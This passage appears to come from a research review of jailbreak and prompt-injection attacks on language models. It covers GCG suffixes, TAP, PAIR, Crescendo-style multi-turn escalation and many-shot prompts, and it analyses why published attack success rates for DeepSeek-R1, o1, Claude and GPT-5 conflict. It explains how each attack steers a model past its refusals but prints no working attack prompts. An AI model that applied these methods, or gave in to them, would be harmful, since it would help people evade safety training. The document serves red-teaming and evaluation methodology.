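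GCG's objective suits reasoning models less well because they reason before they answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) explains that this reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens, which makes it infeasible to target the answer that follows, so the researchers targeted the start of the reasoning instead. But a model that agrees at the start of its reasoning can still refuse in its final answer.

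TAP needs only the target model's answers, so anyone can run it against o3 or Claude through a public service. An attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, and an evaluator model scores the target's answers. TAP drops the least promising versions, and the attacker revises the rest. The TAP paper's abstract, quoted in garak's documentation, reports jailbreaks for more than 80% of requests on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

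*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG and TAP on prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, so the final results didn't depend on a judge's reading of the answers. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%. TAP also took less computing time.

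GCG did no better when it used gradients to propose replacement tokens than when it proposed them at random. Gradients may therefore matter less than one would expect from GCG's design, although both versions scored candidates the same way.

TAP's success depended on the attacker model. When searching for prompts that work across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time with GPT-5 as the attacker and 10.7% with GPT-5-mini. A test with a weak attacker can therefore make the target look safer than it is.

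### Stored prompts on R1 and other open models

The garak audit by Krishna and colleagues found little overall difference between reasoning and chat models, but large differences on its suffix and TAP tests. These are the attack success rates by attempt:

| Chat model and reasoning model | Suffix, chat | Suffix, reasoning | TAP, chat | TAP, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0% | 47.4% | 3.7% | 81.5% |
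| Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ-32B | 0% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Nemotron | 23.1% | 0% | 48.1% | 25.9% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that some reasoning models treat everything in a prompt as meaningful, including a strange suffix that a chat model would ignore. Nemotron did better than its chat counterpart on both tests, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Each method had only one probe, and the audit probably didn't run a new search for either. According to garak's documentation, the default suffix probe combines 13 stored suffixes with two requests, making 26 prompts. The probes that run new GCG and TAP searches are off by default.

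Krishna and colleagues don't specify which versions they used, but their percentages are consistent with the stored prompts. With three samples each, 26 prompts produce 78 answers, and R1's 47.4% is 37 of 78. In a scan recorded by AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the stored TAP set contained nine prompts. These would produce 27 answers, and 81.5% is 22 of 27. The other percentages in the table also correspond to whole numbers of answers.

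The results therefore seem to come from a small number of replayed attacks. On TAP, Nemotron failed 7 times out of 27 and Llama 13 times, a difference that could be due to chance. R1 failed 22 times and V3 once, a gap much too wide to be due to chance, but nine prompts are too few to represent all automated search.

The judge is another problem. Krishna and colleagues say they counted only full compliance, but garak's documentation describes the detector for both probes as counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase. By that rule, a jailbreak succeeds even if the model only wonders what the gibberish means, or if its answer breaks off during the reasoning, before it has refused or complied.

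Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that this kind of rule was unreliable on OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The model rarely used phrases such as "I'm sorry" in its reasoning, so their absence was weak evidence that an attack had worked. The high rates for R1 and QwQ may partly reflect the same problem. V3's 0% on suffixes is more reliable, because every answer must have contained a refusal phrase.

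The stored suffix probe also has no control test without the suffixes. In other tests, R1 answered many harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the suffixes may not have caused all 37 apparent successes.

On HarmBench, Wu, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models partly resisted TAP prompts transferred from another model and were more vulnerable to prompts written by people. This finding covers the DeepSeek family as a whole, so it doesn't directly contradict the garak result for R1, but it is a reason not to treat 81.5% as R1's general vulnerability to TAP.

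The stored TAP prompts may have stayed effective longer than the stored suffixes. In the 2026 scan, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B passed only two of the nine TAP prompts, while a companion AVID record lists it as passing all 26 suffix prompts. This evidence comes from only one model, and the scan used the same refusal-phrase detector.

### Transfer and direct optimisation

Tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found suffixes much less effective. Protect AI reported that o4-mini strongly resisted them, but gave no separate success rate for suffixes. Adversa AI reported in February 2025 that the best-known universal suffix no longer worked and that filters usually caught it before it reached the model. An adversarial prompt from a more recent paper worked on R1 but not on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

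These results don't establish how well the models would resist a suffix optimised specifically for them. Outsiders don't have the weights of o1, o3, o4-mini or Claude, so they can't run GCG on them. They can only find a suffix on another model and test whether it transfers. Suppose A(s) is the success rate of suffix s on the target, and s′ is the best suffix found on a different model. Then

$$A(s') \le \max_s A(s)$$

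Transferred suffixes can have a success rate of zero even if a very effective suffix exists. OpenAI has the weights of its own models, so it can test them more directly, as it did when it studied the effect of reasoning effort.

Automated search with readable prompts doesn't have this limitation. Cisco's program, for example, searched for jailbreaks on o1-preview itself, without its weights.

Having the weights doesn't guarantee success either. Tan and colleagues optimised suffixes directly on gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of the attacks successful on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 12.3% on harmful coding requests. The AdvBench rates were much higher for two small chat models, at 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B.

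Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but the three models also differ in developer, safety training and use of reasoning. They kept the search fairly small to save computing power, so a longer search might have done better on gpt-oss-20b. Direct optimisation can also fail on a chat model. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded 5% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 77% of the time on a Mistral model, and attributes Llama's resistance to Meta's safety training.

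Hofer and colleagues also measured how well GCG strings transferred to newer models. They took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and sent them unchanged to seven other models. Some strings targeted a single task, and others targeted many at once.

| Model | Single-task strings | Multi-task strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used to find the strings) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
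| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The strings often worked on other Qwen models but rarely on models from other developers. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B did slightly better than the ordinary version, the opposite of garak's result for R1 and V3. This part of the study used only 20 combinations of tasks.

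GPT-5 also resisted TAP much better than Qwen3-4B did, even though TAP could use GPT-5's own answers to refine its prompts. TAP succeeded against GPT-5 in under 5% of attempts. But when the multi-task version ran four separate searches for each combination of tasks, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations. These are all prompt-injection results, so the rates for harmful requests could be quite different.

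Ready-made suffixes can still work on open models, as Li and colleagues' 2026 tests showed.

### How suffixes and search compared in 2026

The May 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues compared suffix and search attacks on a wider range of models. It didn't test GCG or TAP themselves, but it included close relatives of both:

- LLM-Adaptive combines a template that makes the model begin by agreeing with a suffix found by random search, according to garak's documentation.
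- PAIR has one model rewrite prompts for another, and TAP is a more general version of it.
- AutoDAN-Turbo also uses language models to write prompts, and keeps a library of strategies.

The table gives their attack success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Model | LLM-Adaptive | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 14% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 54.5% | 11.5% |
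| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 47.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 80% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 54% | 55% |

The suffix attack almost never worked on o1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the two search attacks sometimes did. The benchmark didn't include o1, o3 or R1.

DeepSeek-V3's results show how misleading replayed attacks can be. V3 refused every stored suffix prompt and almost every stored TAP prompt in the garak audit, but here LLM-Adaptive succeeded 99% of the time and PAIR 54%. The two tests also used different requests and judges, and LLM-Adaptive's template may account for much of its success, but V3 clearly wasn't safe from automated attacks. R1's much higher garak scores therefore don't prove that it was more vulnerable than V3 to a new search.

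HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so Xu and colleagues also tested requests that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. On these requests, PAIR's success rate rose to 36% on o1-mini and 32% on Claude, while LLM-Adaptive's was 0% and 8%. LLM-Adaptive rose from 0% to 74% on Qwen2.5-Max, so a 0% success rate on a well-known benchmark doesn't always indicate general resistance. Small differences in this study mean little because some of its figures conflict. For example, AutoDAN-Turbo's HarmBench success rate on Claude is 18.5% in the main results but 37% in an appendix.

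To measure transfer, Xu and colleagues created prompts using four source models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then sent the prompts to Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The transfer ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

where α is the success rate on the source model and η is the success rate on the target.

| Attack | Average success rate on the targets | Average transfer ratio |
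|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.0% | 0.65 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 |

LLM-Adaptive had the highest success rate after transfer but lost the most effectiveness relative to the source model. PAIR's ratio is above 1 because its prompts often worked better on the targets than on the sources. Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt written against a well-protected model can fail on that model but still work on one with weaker protections.

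LLM-Adaptive's 43.4% seems to conflict with Hofer and colleagues' tests, in which GCG strings almost never transferred between developers' models. The targets probably explain much of the difference, since Xu and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, not models like GPT-5 and Claude. LLM-Adaptive's readable template may also transfer better than its suffix. Xu and colleagues themselves attribute the result to models' tendency to continue from an agreeing opening.

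Xu and colleagues also tested LlamaGuard, an external filter, on two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The filter cut LLM-Adaptive's success rate by more than 99% on both models, but it cut PAIR's by only 25% on Mistral and not at all on Llama. So a suffix may fail against a company's service because a filter blocks it, while a readable prompt still reaches the model.

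## Multi-turn escalation and many-shot prompts

In an escalation attack, each message builds on the model's last answer and asks for slightly more. Russinovich and colleagues named the method Crescendo and showed that it worked on the leading chat models of early 2024, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's models. They also wrote a program that automates it.

In a multi-turn escalation, no single message has to look harmful. A history student could ask how soldiers improvised weapons in a past war, and only the series of questions shows where the conversation is heading. A filter that checks one message at a time has little to detect, and each request goes only slightly beyond something the model has already said.

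Many-shot prompts also put a lot of text before the harmful request, but the attacker writes all of it. A single message contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, followed by the real request.

### Why each step looks acceptable

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) examines how escalation affects the internal state of a small chat model, Llama-3-8B. It also tests a version hardened with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time on the hardened model, compared with 64.2% on the original.

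The researchers trained classifiers on single-prompt examples to tell harmful answers from harmless ones by the model's internal state. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then applied them to the final, harmful answers from five successful escalations, varying how much of the earlier conversation the model received. The classifiers tended to mark less of the answer as harmful as more of the conversation was included, usually with a sharp drop once one earlier exchange was included. The answer's wording stayed the same, so the change came from the context.

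This supports the idea that escalation keeps a conversation looking harmless to the model itself. But the classifiers were trained only on single prompts, so their results may reflect some other difference between those and long conversations.

The May 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One of the defences it tested, Hidden State Guard, screens prompts by the internal state they produce. On two small chat models, it cut the success rates of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96%. The two exceptions were translation into other languages and ActorBreaker, the benchmark's only multi-turn attack, whose success rate fell by only 32% on one model and 46% on the other.

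### Early tests by people

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) describes how experienced testers at the data company Scale AI attacked four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B. Up to three people in turn tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, each person spending up to 30 minutes on it. Reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

The testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests for some of the four models. On three of them, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. On the fourth, Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for earlier attacks.

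About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, but escalation may not have caused them. The testers could use any tactic, including disguised text and direct requests, and a second message may have been just another try after a refusal. People also differ from programs in many ways besides the number of turns they use. Li and colleagues suggested that future work limit human testers to one turn, which would separate these effects.

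In *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* (January 2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, applied escalation to DeepSeek. The team tried Crescendo and two techniques of its own: Bad Likert Judge, which has the model grade harmful material, and Deceptive Delight, which mixes a forbidden topic with harmless ones. All three produced harmful output, including malicious code and instructions for an incendiary weapon. The first answers were often general, and follow-up questions drew out the detail.

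These tests are weak evidence about R1. Unit 42 tested an unnamed distilled model, which it described as one of the largest and most popular open-source ones. A distilled model is usually a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, so its safety training can differ from R1's. Unit 42 saw no reason to expect different results from DeepSeek's web service, but that service can include an external filter, which stopped most jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test.

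Unit 42 also described high bypass rates but published no figures. The seven scenarios it listed show that the techniques can work, but not how often.

### Replayed conversations

In its August 2025 exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI included human-written conversations in which the user tried to get the model to break a rule set in an opening system message, such as answering only in poems. OpenAI did not use these conversations to elicit dangerous help. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3.

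Human testers wrote the user's messages while attacking particular models. OpenAI then sent the same messages, in the same order, to the other models. OpenAI had built the set to probe its own models, so it expected Claude to do well. It warned that other models might have vulnerabilities the replay didn't test.

Replay is a particular problem for conversations because each message depends on the answer before it. Suppose a tester asked in the third message for more detail on the second item in a list. If the new model gives a different list, or no list, that message no longer makes sense. A human attacker would change it, but replay sends it as it was. Replay also favours the new model because the stored messages were selected for working on the old one.

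Even a small change to a model can stop a stored attack from working. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, most prompts that had beaten o1-preview at one level of reasoning effort failed at the others. A low success rate for replayed prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts prompts to it.

### Live escalation against reasoning models

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested live multi-turn attacks on 21 models, ten with reasoning turned on. It used 159 HarmBench requests, limited the attack budget and counted success per request. The table gives results for four of the reasoning models under Crescendo and X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan and revise the conversation.

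| Model, with reasoning on | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% |

Escalation still worked on these 2025 models, but the choice of attack could greatly change the result. An auditor who used only X-Teaming would have found Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost immune, while Crescendo succeeded against it on 49 of the 159 requests. The results for commercial models may also include the effect of their developers' filters.

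Of the 21 models, those tested with reasoning on had an average Crescendo success rate of 48%, compared with 62% for those tested without it. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because no model appears in both groups and the group without reasoning contains many small open models. Crescendo's success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5, tested without reasoning, was 21.4%, lower than against Sonnet 4.5.

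The comparison doesn't include R1 or o3. Xu and colleagues found that ActorBreaker succeeded 53% of the time on o1-mini, an earlier reasoning model. It succeeded 35.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though extended thinking may have been off.

### Escalation or extra attempts?

A long conversation gives the attacker more chances, so a higher success rate doesn't prove that escalation itself helps. In Cisco's tests of May 2026, multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about five times as often as single prompts. If attempts were independent, an attacker could match that success rate with about five single prompts per request. The equivalent is about ten prompts for GPT-5.4 and about seven for Gemini 3 Pro. The true numbers are probably higher, because attempts aren't independent and a model may refuse some requests every time. Even so, extra attempts could explain much of the difference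 between single-prompt and multi-turn results.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on their budget. They first followed each attack's original design, with up to 50 exchanges, and then allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted only the successes on which three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5:

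| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming lost 43% to 57% of their success when the budget shrank, so a good part of that success had come from extra searching. The judges had an even larger effect on Foot-in-the-Door's results. Crescendo rose from last place to second, and its success rate hardly changed with the budget.

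Repetition can still help Crescendo, despite its stability. This implementation retries a refused message or moves on, but never starts a new conversation, so it made little use of the larger budget. In a separate test, the researchers ran Crescendo's prompt-writing method from the beginning up to 15 times on each request that had not yet succeeded. More requests succeeded with repeated runs, mostly in the first few.

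Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the strictest conditions, both base each message on the model's last answer. The other three use messages planned in advance, although they can reword one that fails. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when it was given another attack's method of writing prompts. Adapting to the answers therefore seems to matter, which is another reason to distrust replayed conversations.

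None of these comparisons includes an attacker limited to single messages. A proper control would use the same requests, the same attacker model and the same judge in two conditions. In one, the attacker would escalate within a conversation. In the other, it would send every message in a new conversation, revising the request after each refusal. For a budget of B messages, the benefit of escalation would be

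$$G(B)=\text{ASR}_{\text{one conversation}}(B)-\text{ASR}_{\text{new conversations}}(B)$$

with both rates counted by request. If escalation were only a way of getting more attempts, G would be about zero. This is a demanding test, since the early messages of an escalation don't ask for anything forbidden. With five messages, the escalating attacker may make only one real attempt, while the other makes five.

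Xu and colleagues' benchmark contains a rough version of this control, because PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single prompt.

| Model | ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | PAIR (repeated single prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 53% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 80% |

The multi-turn attack did better than PAIR on seven of the ten models in the benchmark. On Llama-3-8B, the only model for which Xu and colleagues measured token use, it used about 82,000 tokens per request and PAIR about 74,000. Using about 10% more tokens is unlikely to explain a success rate nearly twice as high. Escalation therefore probably helped on Llama, and perhaps on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the gaps were also large. But the two attacks also write their prompts differently, which may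 contribute to the gaps, and PAIR did better on Gemini and Qwen3-235B.

A third condition would put the whole conversation into one message, to separate the effect of its content from that of the turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this with their five conversations. The classifiers gave nearly the same results as before, and the attacks generally still worked. The content seems to have mattered more than the turns, at least on this small model. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that identical content could succeed in one format and fail in the other, so the format can matter too.

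Bullwinkel and colleagues' single message included answers that the model had given during the original escalation. An attacker starting with one message would have to write those answers, so the single message isn't a practical shortcut.

### Many-shot prompts

In a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes the answers as separate examples of compliance, not as steps towards one request. The technique dates from 2024. It exploits a model's tendency to continue the pattern in the examples, and it generally works better with more of them. It should be easier to filter than escalation because the whole attack is in one long message.

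In Zaremba and colleagues' tests, many-shot prompts rarely worked on o1-preview and o1-mini, though they worked more often when the requests were in the past tense. OpenAI hadn't trained these models to resist the attack, so reasoning may have helped them resist it. In a related experiment, 64 examples were enough to compromise the models when they did very little reasoning.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that heavy many-shot prompts mostly failed on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as well. With about 60 prompts for each variation, even zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5%. Grading errors are unlikely to have hidden many successes, because the grader's usual mistake was to mark safe answers as harmful.

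The result covers OpenAI's stored many-shot prompts, not versions adapted to Claude. OpenAI also didn't report how its chat models handled the same prompts, so the test can't show whether reasoning explains the result.

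## Why the audits' success rates conflict

Published jailbreak success rates for DeepSeek-R1 range from about 4%, with DeepSeek's external filter on, to 100%. The same model could produce all of these rates, because the result depends on how many attempts the auditor makes, how the auditor averages them, who judges the answers and whether an external filter is on. Each of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

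### One attempt or many

If every attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, and one that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison that they criticise. In that comparison, a new attack scored 89% and GCG, the suffix search, scored 31% on the same Llama 2 model, but the new attack could use the best of 392 answers to each request and GCG had only one.

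By this formula, two very different success rates for R1 could both be right. In the garak audit by Krishna and colleagues, attempts on R1 succeeded 35% of the time on average. Cisco reported 100%, but it counted a request as broken once its program had found one working jailbreak, no matter how many earlier attempts had failed. If every attempt on every request had a 35% chance of success, 11 independent attempts per request would break 99% of requests, and an auditor with 50 requests would have about a 64% chance of breaking them all.

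Cisco tested R1 with 50 harmful requests and didn't report how many attempts it made. News reports confused requests with attempts. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had sent R1 50 common jailbreak prompts, and SecurityWeek wrote that every jailbreak attempt had succeeded.

Allowing many attempts also makes models look more alike. Suppose single attempts succeed 35% of the time on one model and 2.7% on another, a thirteenfold difference. The chance of at least one success in 11 attempts is then 99% for the first and 26% for the second, less than a fourfold difference. Enkrypt AI's 11-fold gap between R1 and o1 therefore doesn't have to conflict with the fourfold gap between R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's test.

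The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, but requests differ. If each request has a 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts break 88% of them. The average is also 10% when one request in ten always works and the others never do, but then 20 attempts still break only 10%. For a given average, the formula therefore gives the highest rate that independent attempts could reach. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed it.

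Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they sent 100 malicious requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings. Under nearly every setting, about 20% of single answers were harmful. But more randomness gave more requests at least a small chance of success, which raised the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. In another test, they sent harmful requests 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar budget. The two studies used different judges, but repetition alone may account for much of the success that auditors credit to a technique.

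Even a few repeats can change the success rate. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that most of the increase on several small models came within about three answers per prompt. The garak audit took three answers per prompt and averaged them. If it had counted a prompt as successful when any answer was harmful, R1's 35% could have become 73% under the formula.

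OpenAI used a third method of counting, Goodness@0.1, which scores only the most harmful tenth of the answers. If a model gives fully harmful answers to 36 of 1,200 prompts (60 questions with 20 variations each) and refuses the rest, the success rate by attempt is 3%. Its Goodness@0.1 is 0.7, because 84 of the 120 answers scored are refusals. The success rate by request could be anything from 3%, if the harmful answers fall on two questions, to 60%, if they fall on 36.

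### How the average weights each attack

The average success rates in the garak audit were 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the chat models. These averages depend on how many probes (attack tests) each category contains.

| Attack category | Probes | Chat models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN role-play | 17 | 37.62% | 41.51% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.39% | 58.24% |
| Malware generation | 4 | 84.40% | 65.50% |
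| Code for attacking web pages | 4 | 33.11% | 4.40% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.42% | 53.22% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.70% | 29.90% |
| TAP | 1 | 30.83% | 62.97% |

To give each category equal weight, add up each column and divide by seven:

$$\text{Chat: } \frac{310.47}{7} \approx 44.4\% \qquad\qquad \text{Reasoning: } \frac{315.74}{7} \approx 45.1\%$$

The order reverses because the suffix and TAP tests, on which the reasoning models did much worse, now count for two-sevenths of the total instead of two thirty-fifths. Weighting the categories by their number of probes gives 47.2% for chat models and 43.8% for reasoning models. These figures are close to the published averages but not identical, so Krishna and colleagues may have averaged slightly differently.

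The effect on R1 is larger. Its published average was 34.9%, better than DeepSeek-V3's 39.1%. With equal weights, R1's rate rises to 46.7% and V3's falls to 38.2%. R1's results by category range from 0% for web-page attacks to 81.5% for TAP, so different weights could produce any average between those two.

Weighting the categories equally isn't more correct, because it gives one TAP probe, which probably contained only nine stored prompts, as much influence as 17 DAN probes. The right weights depend on which attacks the auditor expects, so a reader who expects different attacks needs the results for each category.

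### How much a small sample can show

If an auditor tests n requests and all succeed, the lower end L of the exact 95% confidence interval satisfies Lⁿ = 0.025. If none succeed, the upper end U satisfies (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.025. Mixed results require a longer calculation based on the same principle.

| Test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, R1 | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Cisco, o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 15% to 40% |
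| Adversa AI, R1 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Adversa AI, o1 | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |

(A common approximation puts the lower end for o1-preview at 16%.)

Adversa AI's intervals for R1 and o1 overlap, but its test still offers some evidence that R1 was weaker. If the four successes had fallen at random among the eight trials, the chance of all four landing on the same model would have been 2 in 70, or about 3%. The test provides almost no information about the size of the gap.

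Adversa AI used only four prompts, so a single recording error changes a model's score by 25 points, and its text and table differ on two of the four. For the programming prompt, part of the difference may come from how Adversa AI counted attempts, since that prompt needed two requests to work on Google's Gemini model. The counting method can't explain the difference for the adversarial prompt, where the number in the text is higher than the one in the table.

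Choosing the best of many attacks also biases the success rate upward. Suppose an auditor tries 30 jailbreaks on 30 requests, and each one really works 10% of the time. If their results are independent, the top scorer will succeed on about 22% of the requests on average, just by luck. CAISI guarded against this when it tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents running on GLM-5.2 and other models. It picked the best of 31 public attacks using one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on another.

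These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They would be just as narrow if the judge were wrong about every answer.

### Judges that make different mistakes

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four automatic judges with people's majority verdicts on the same 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's flagged answers that people also considered harmful. Recall is the share of the harmful answers that the judge flagged. Gao's figures imply that people considered about 45% of the answers harmful, which lets us calculate the success rate each judge would have reported.

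| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same set of answers could therefore have a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending only on the judge. The three weaker judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the range would probably be narrower among the larger models that many auditors use.

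A judge can also distort comparisons between models by making different mistakes on each. If the true success rate is α, the judge's recall is t, and it wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, the expected result is

$$\text{reported ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, the judge flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model therefore appears 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge makes different errors on it.

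OpenAI reported that errors by its automatic grader also explained most of the small gap between the Claude 4 models and o3 and o4-mini in its August 2025 tests. In one prompt, a landlord who despised children, old people and disabled people asked for a professional way to hide it from prospective tenants. The grader counted Sonnet 4's refusal as safe but Opus 4's answer as a successful jailbreak, although Opus 4 had listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

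Goodness@0.1 magnifies such errors because it uses only the answers the grader rated most harmful. If a model refused everything but the grader wrongly gave 3% of its answers the worst rating, its score would fall from 1 to 0.7.

Repeated attempts also magnify judges' errors. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 20 such answers about a third of the time. With 20 attempts per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore appear to fail on about a third of requests. In one comparison of real attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of a prompt, had the highest success rate before a correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first. Cisco reduced the problem by having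 people verify the jailbreaks its program found.

Audits that use the same benchmark may use different judges to score the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek found HarmBench's classifier unreliable and used GPT-4o instead. In Gao's test, the classifier agreed with people on 90% of the answers. Both findings may be right, because Gao used the same answers that HarmBench's creators had used to validate the classifier, while DeepSeek was judging newer models, including one that writes out long reasoning.

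### Requests that aren't clearly harmful

Auditors who report a success rate also assume that a good model would refuse every request in the test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, removed or rewrote between 32.5% and 55.7% of the prompts in four common test sets because those prompts were harmless or not clearly harmful.

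If a share b of the requests are ones that any model would answer, and attacks succeed on a share α of the rest, then

$$\text{reported ASR} = b + (1-b)\alpha$$

With a third of the requests in the first group and a true success rate of 10%, the reported rate is 40%.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden. Without any jailbreak, the models in that study had answered 31% to 52% of them. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that, of ten requests about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks worked on over 80% of requests in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules.

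The R1 audits have milder versions of this problem, such as the HarmBench requests for song lyrics that DeepSeek blames for R1's poor score there. Cisco's 50 requests covered six of HarmBench's seven categories, so its mix differed from DeepSeek's. Requests like those for lyrics can't explain R1's results on overtly malicious requests, such as the 94% that NIST reported for the updated R1-0528.

### Model weights, API or app

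DeepSeek's own test with jailbreak templates gives the clearest measure of what an external filter can do. GPT-4o sorted the answers into unsafe, safe and rejected. These are the results from *DeepSeek-R1*:

| System | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, plain | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
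| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
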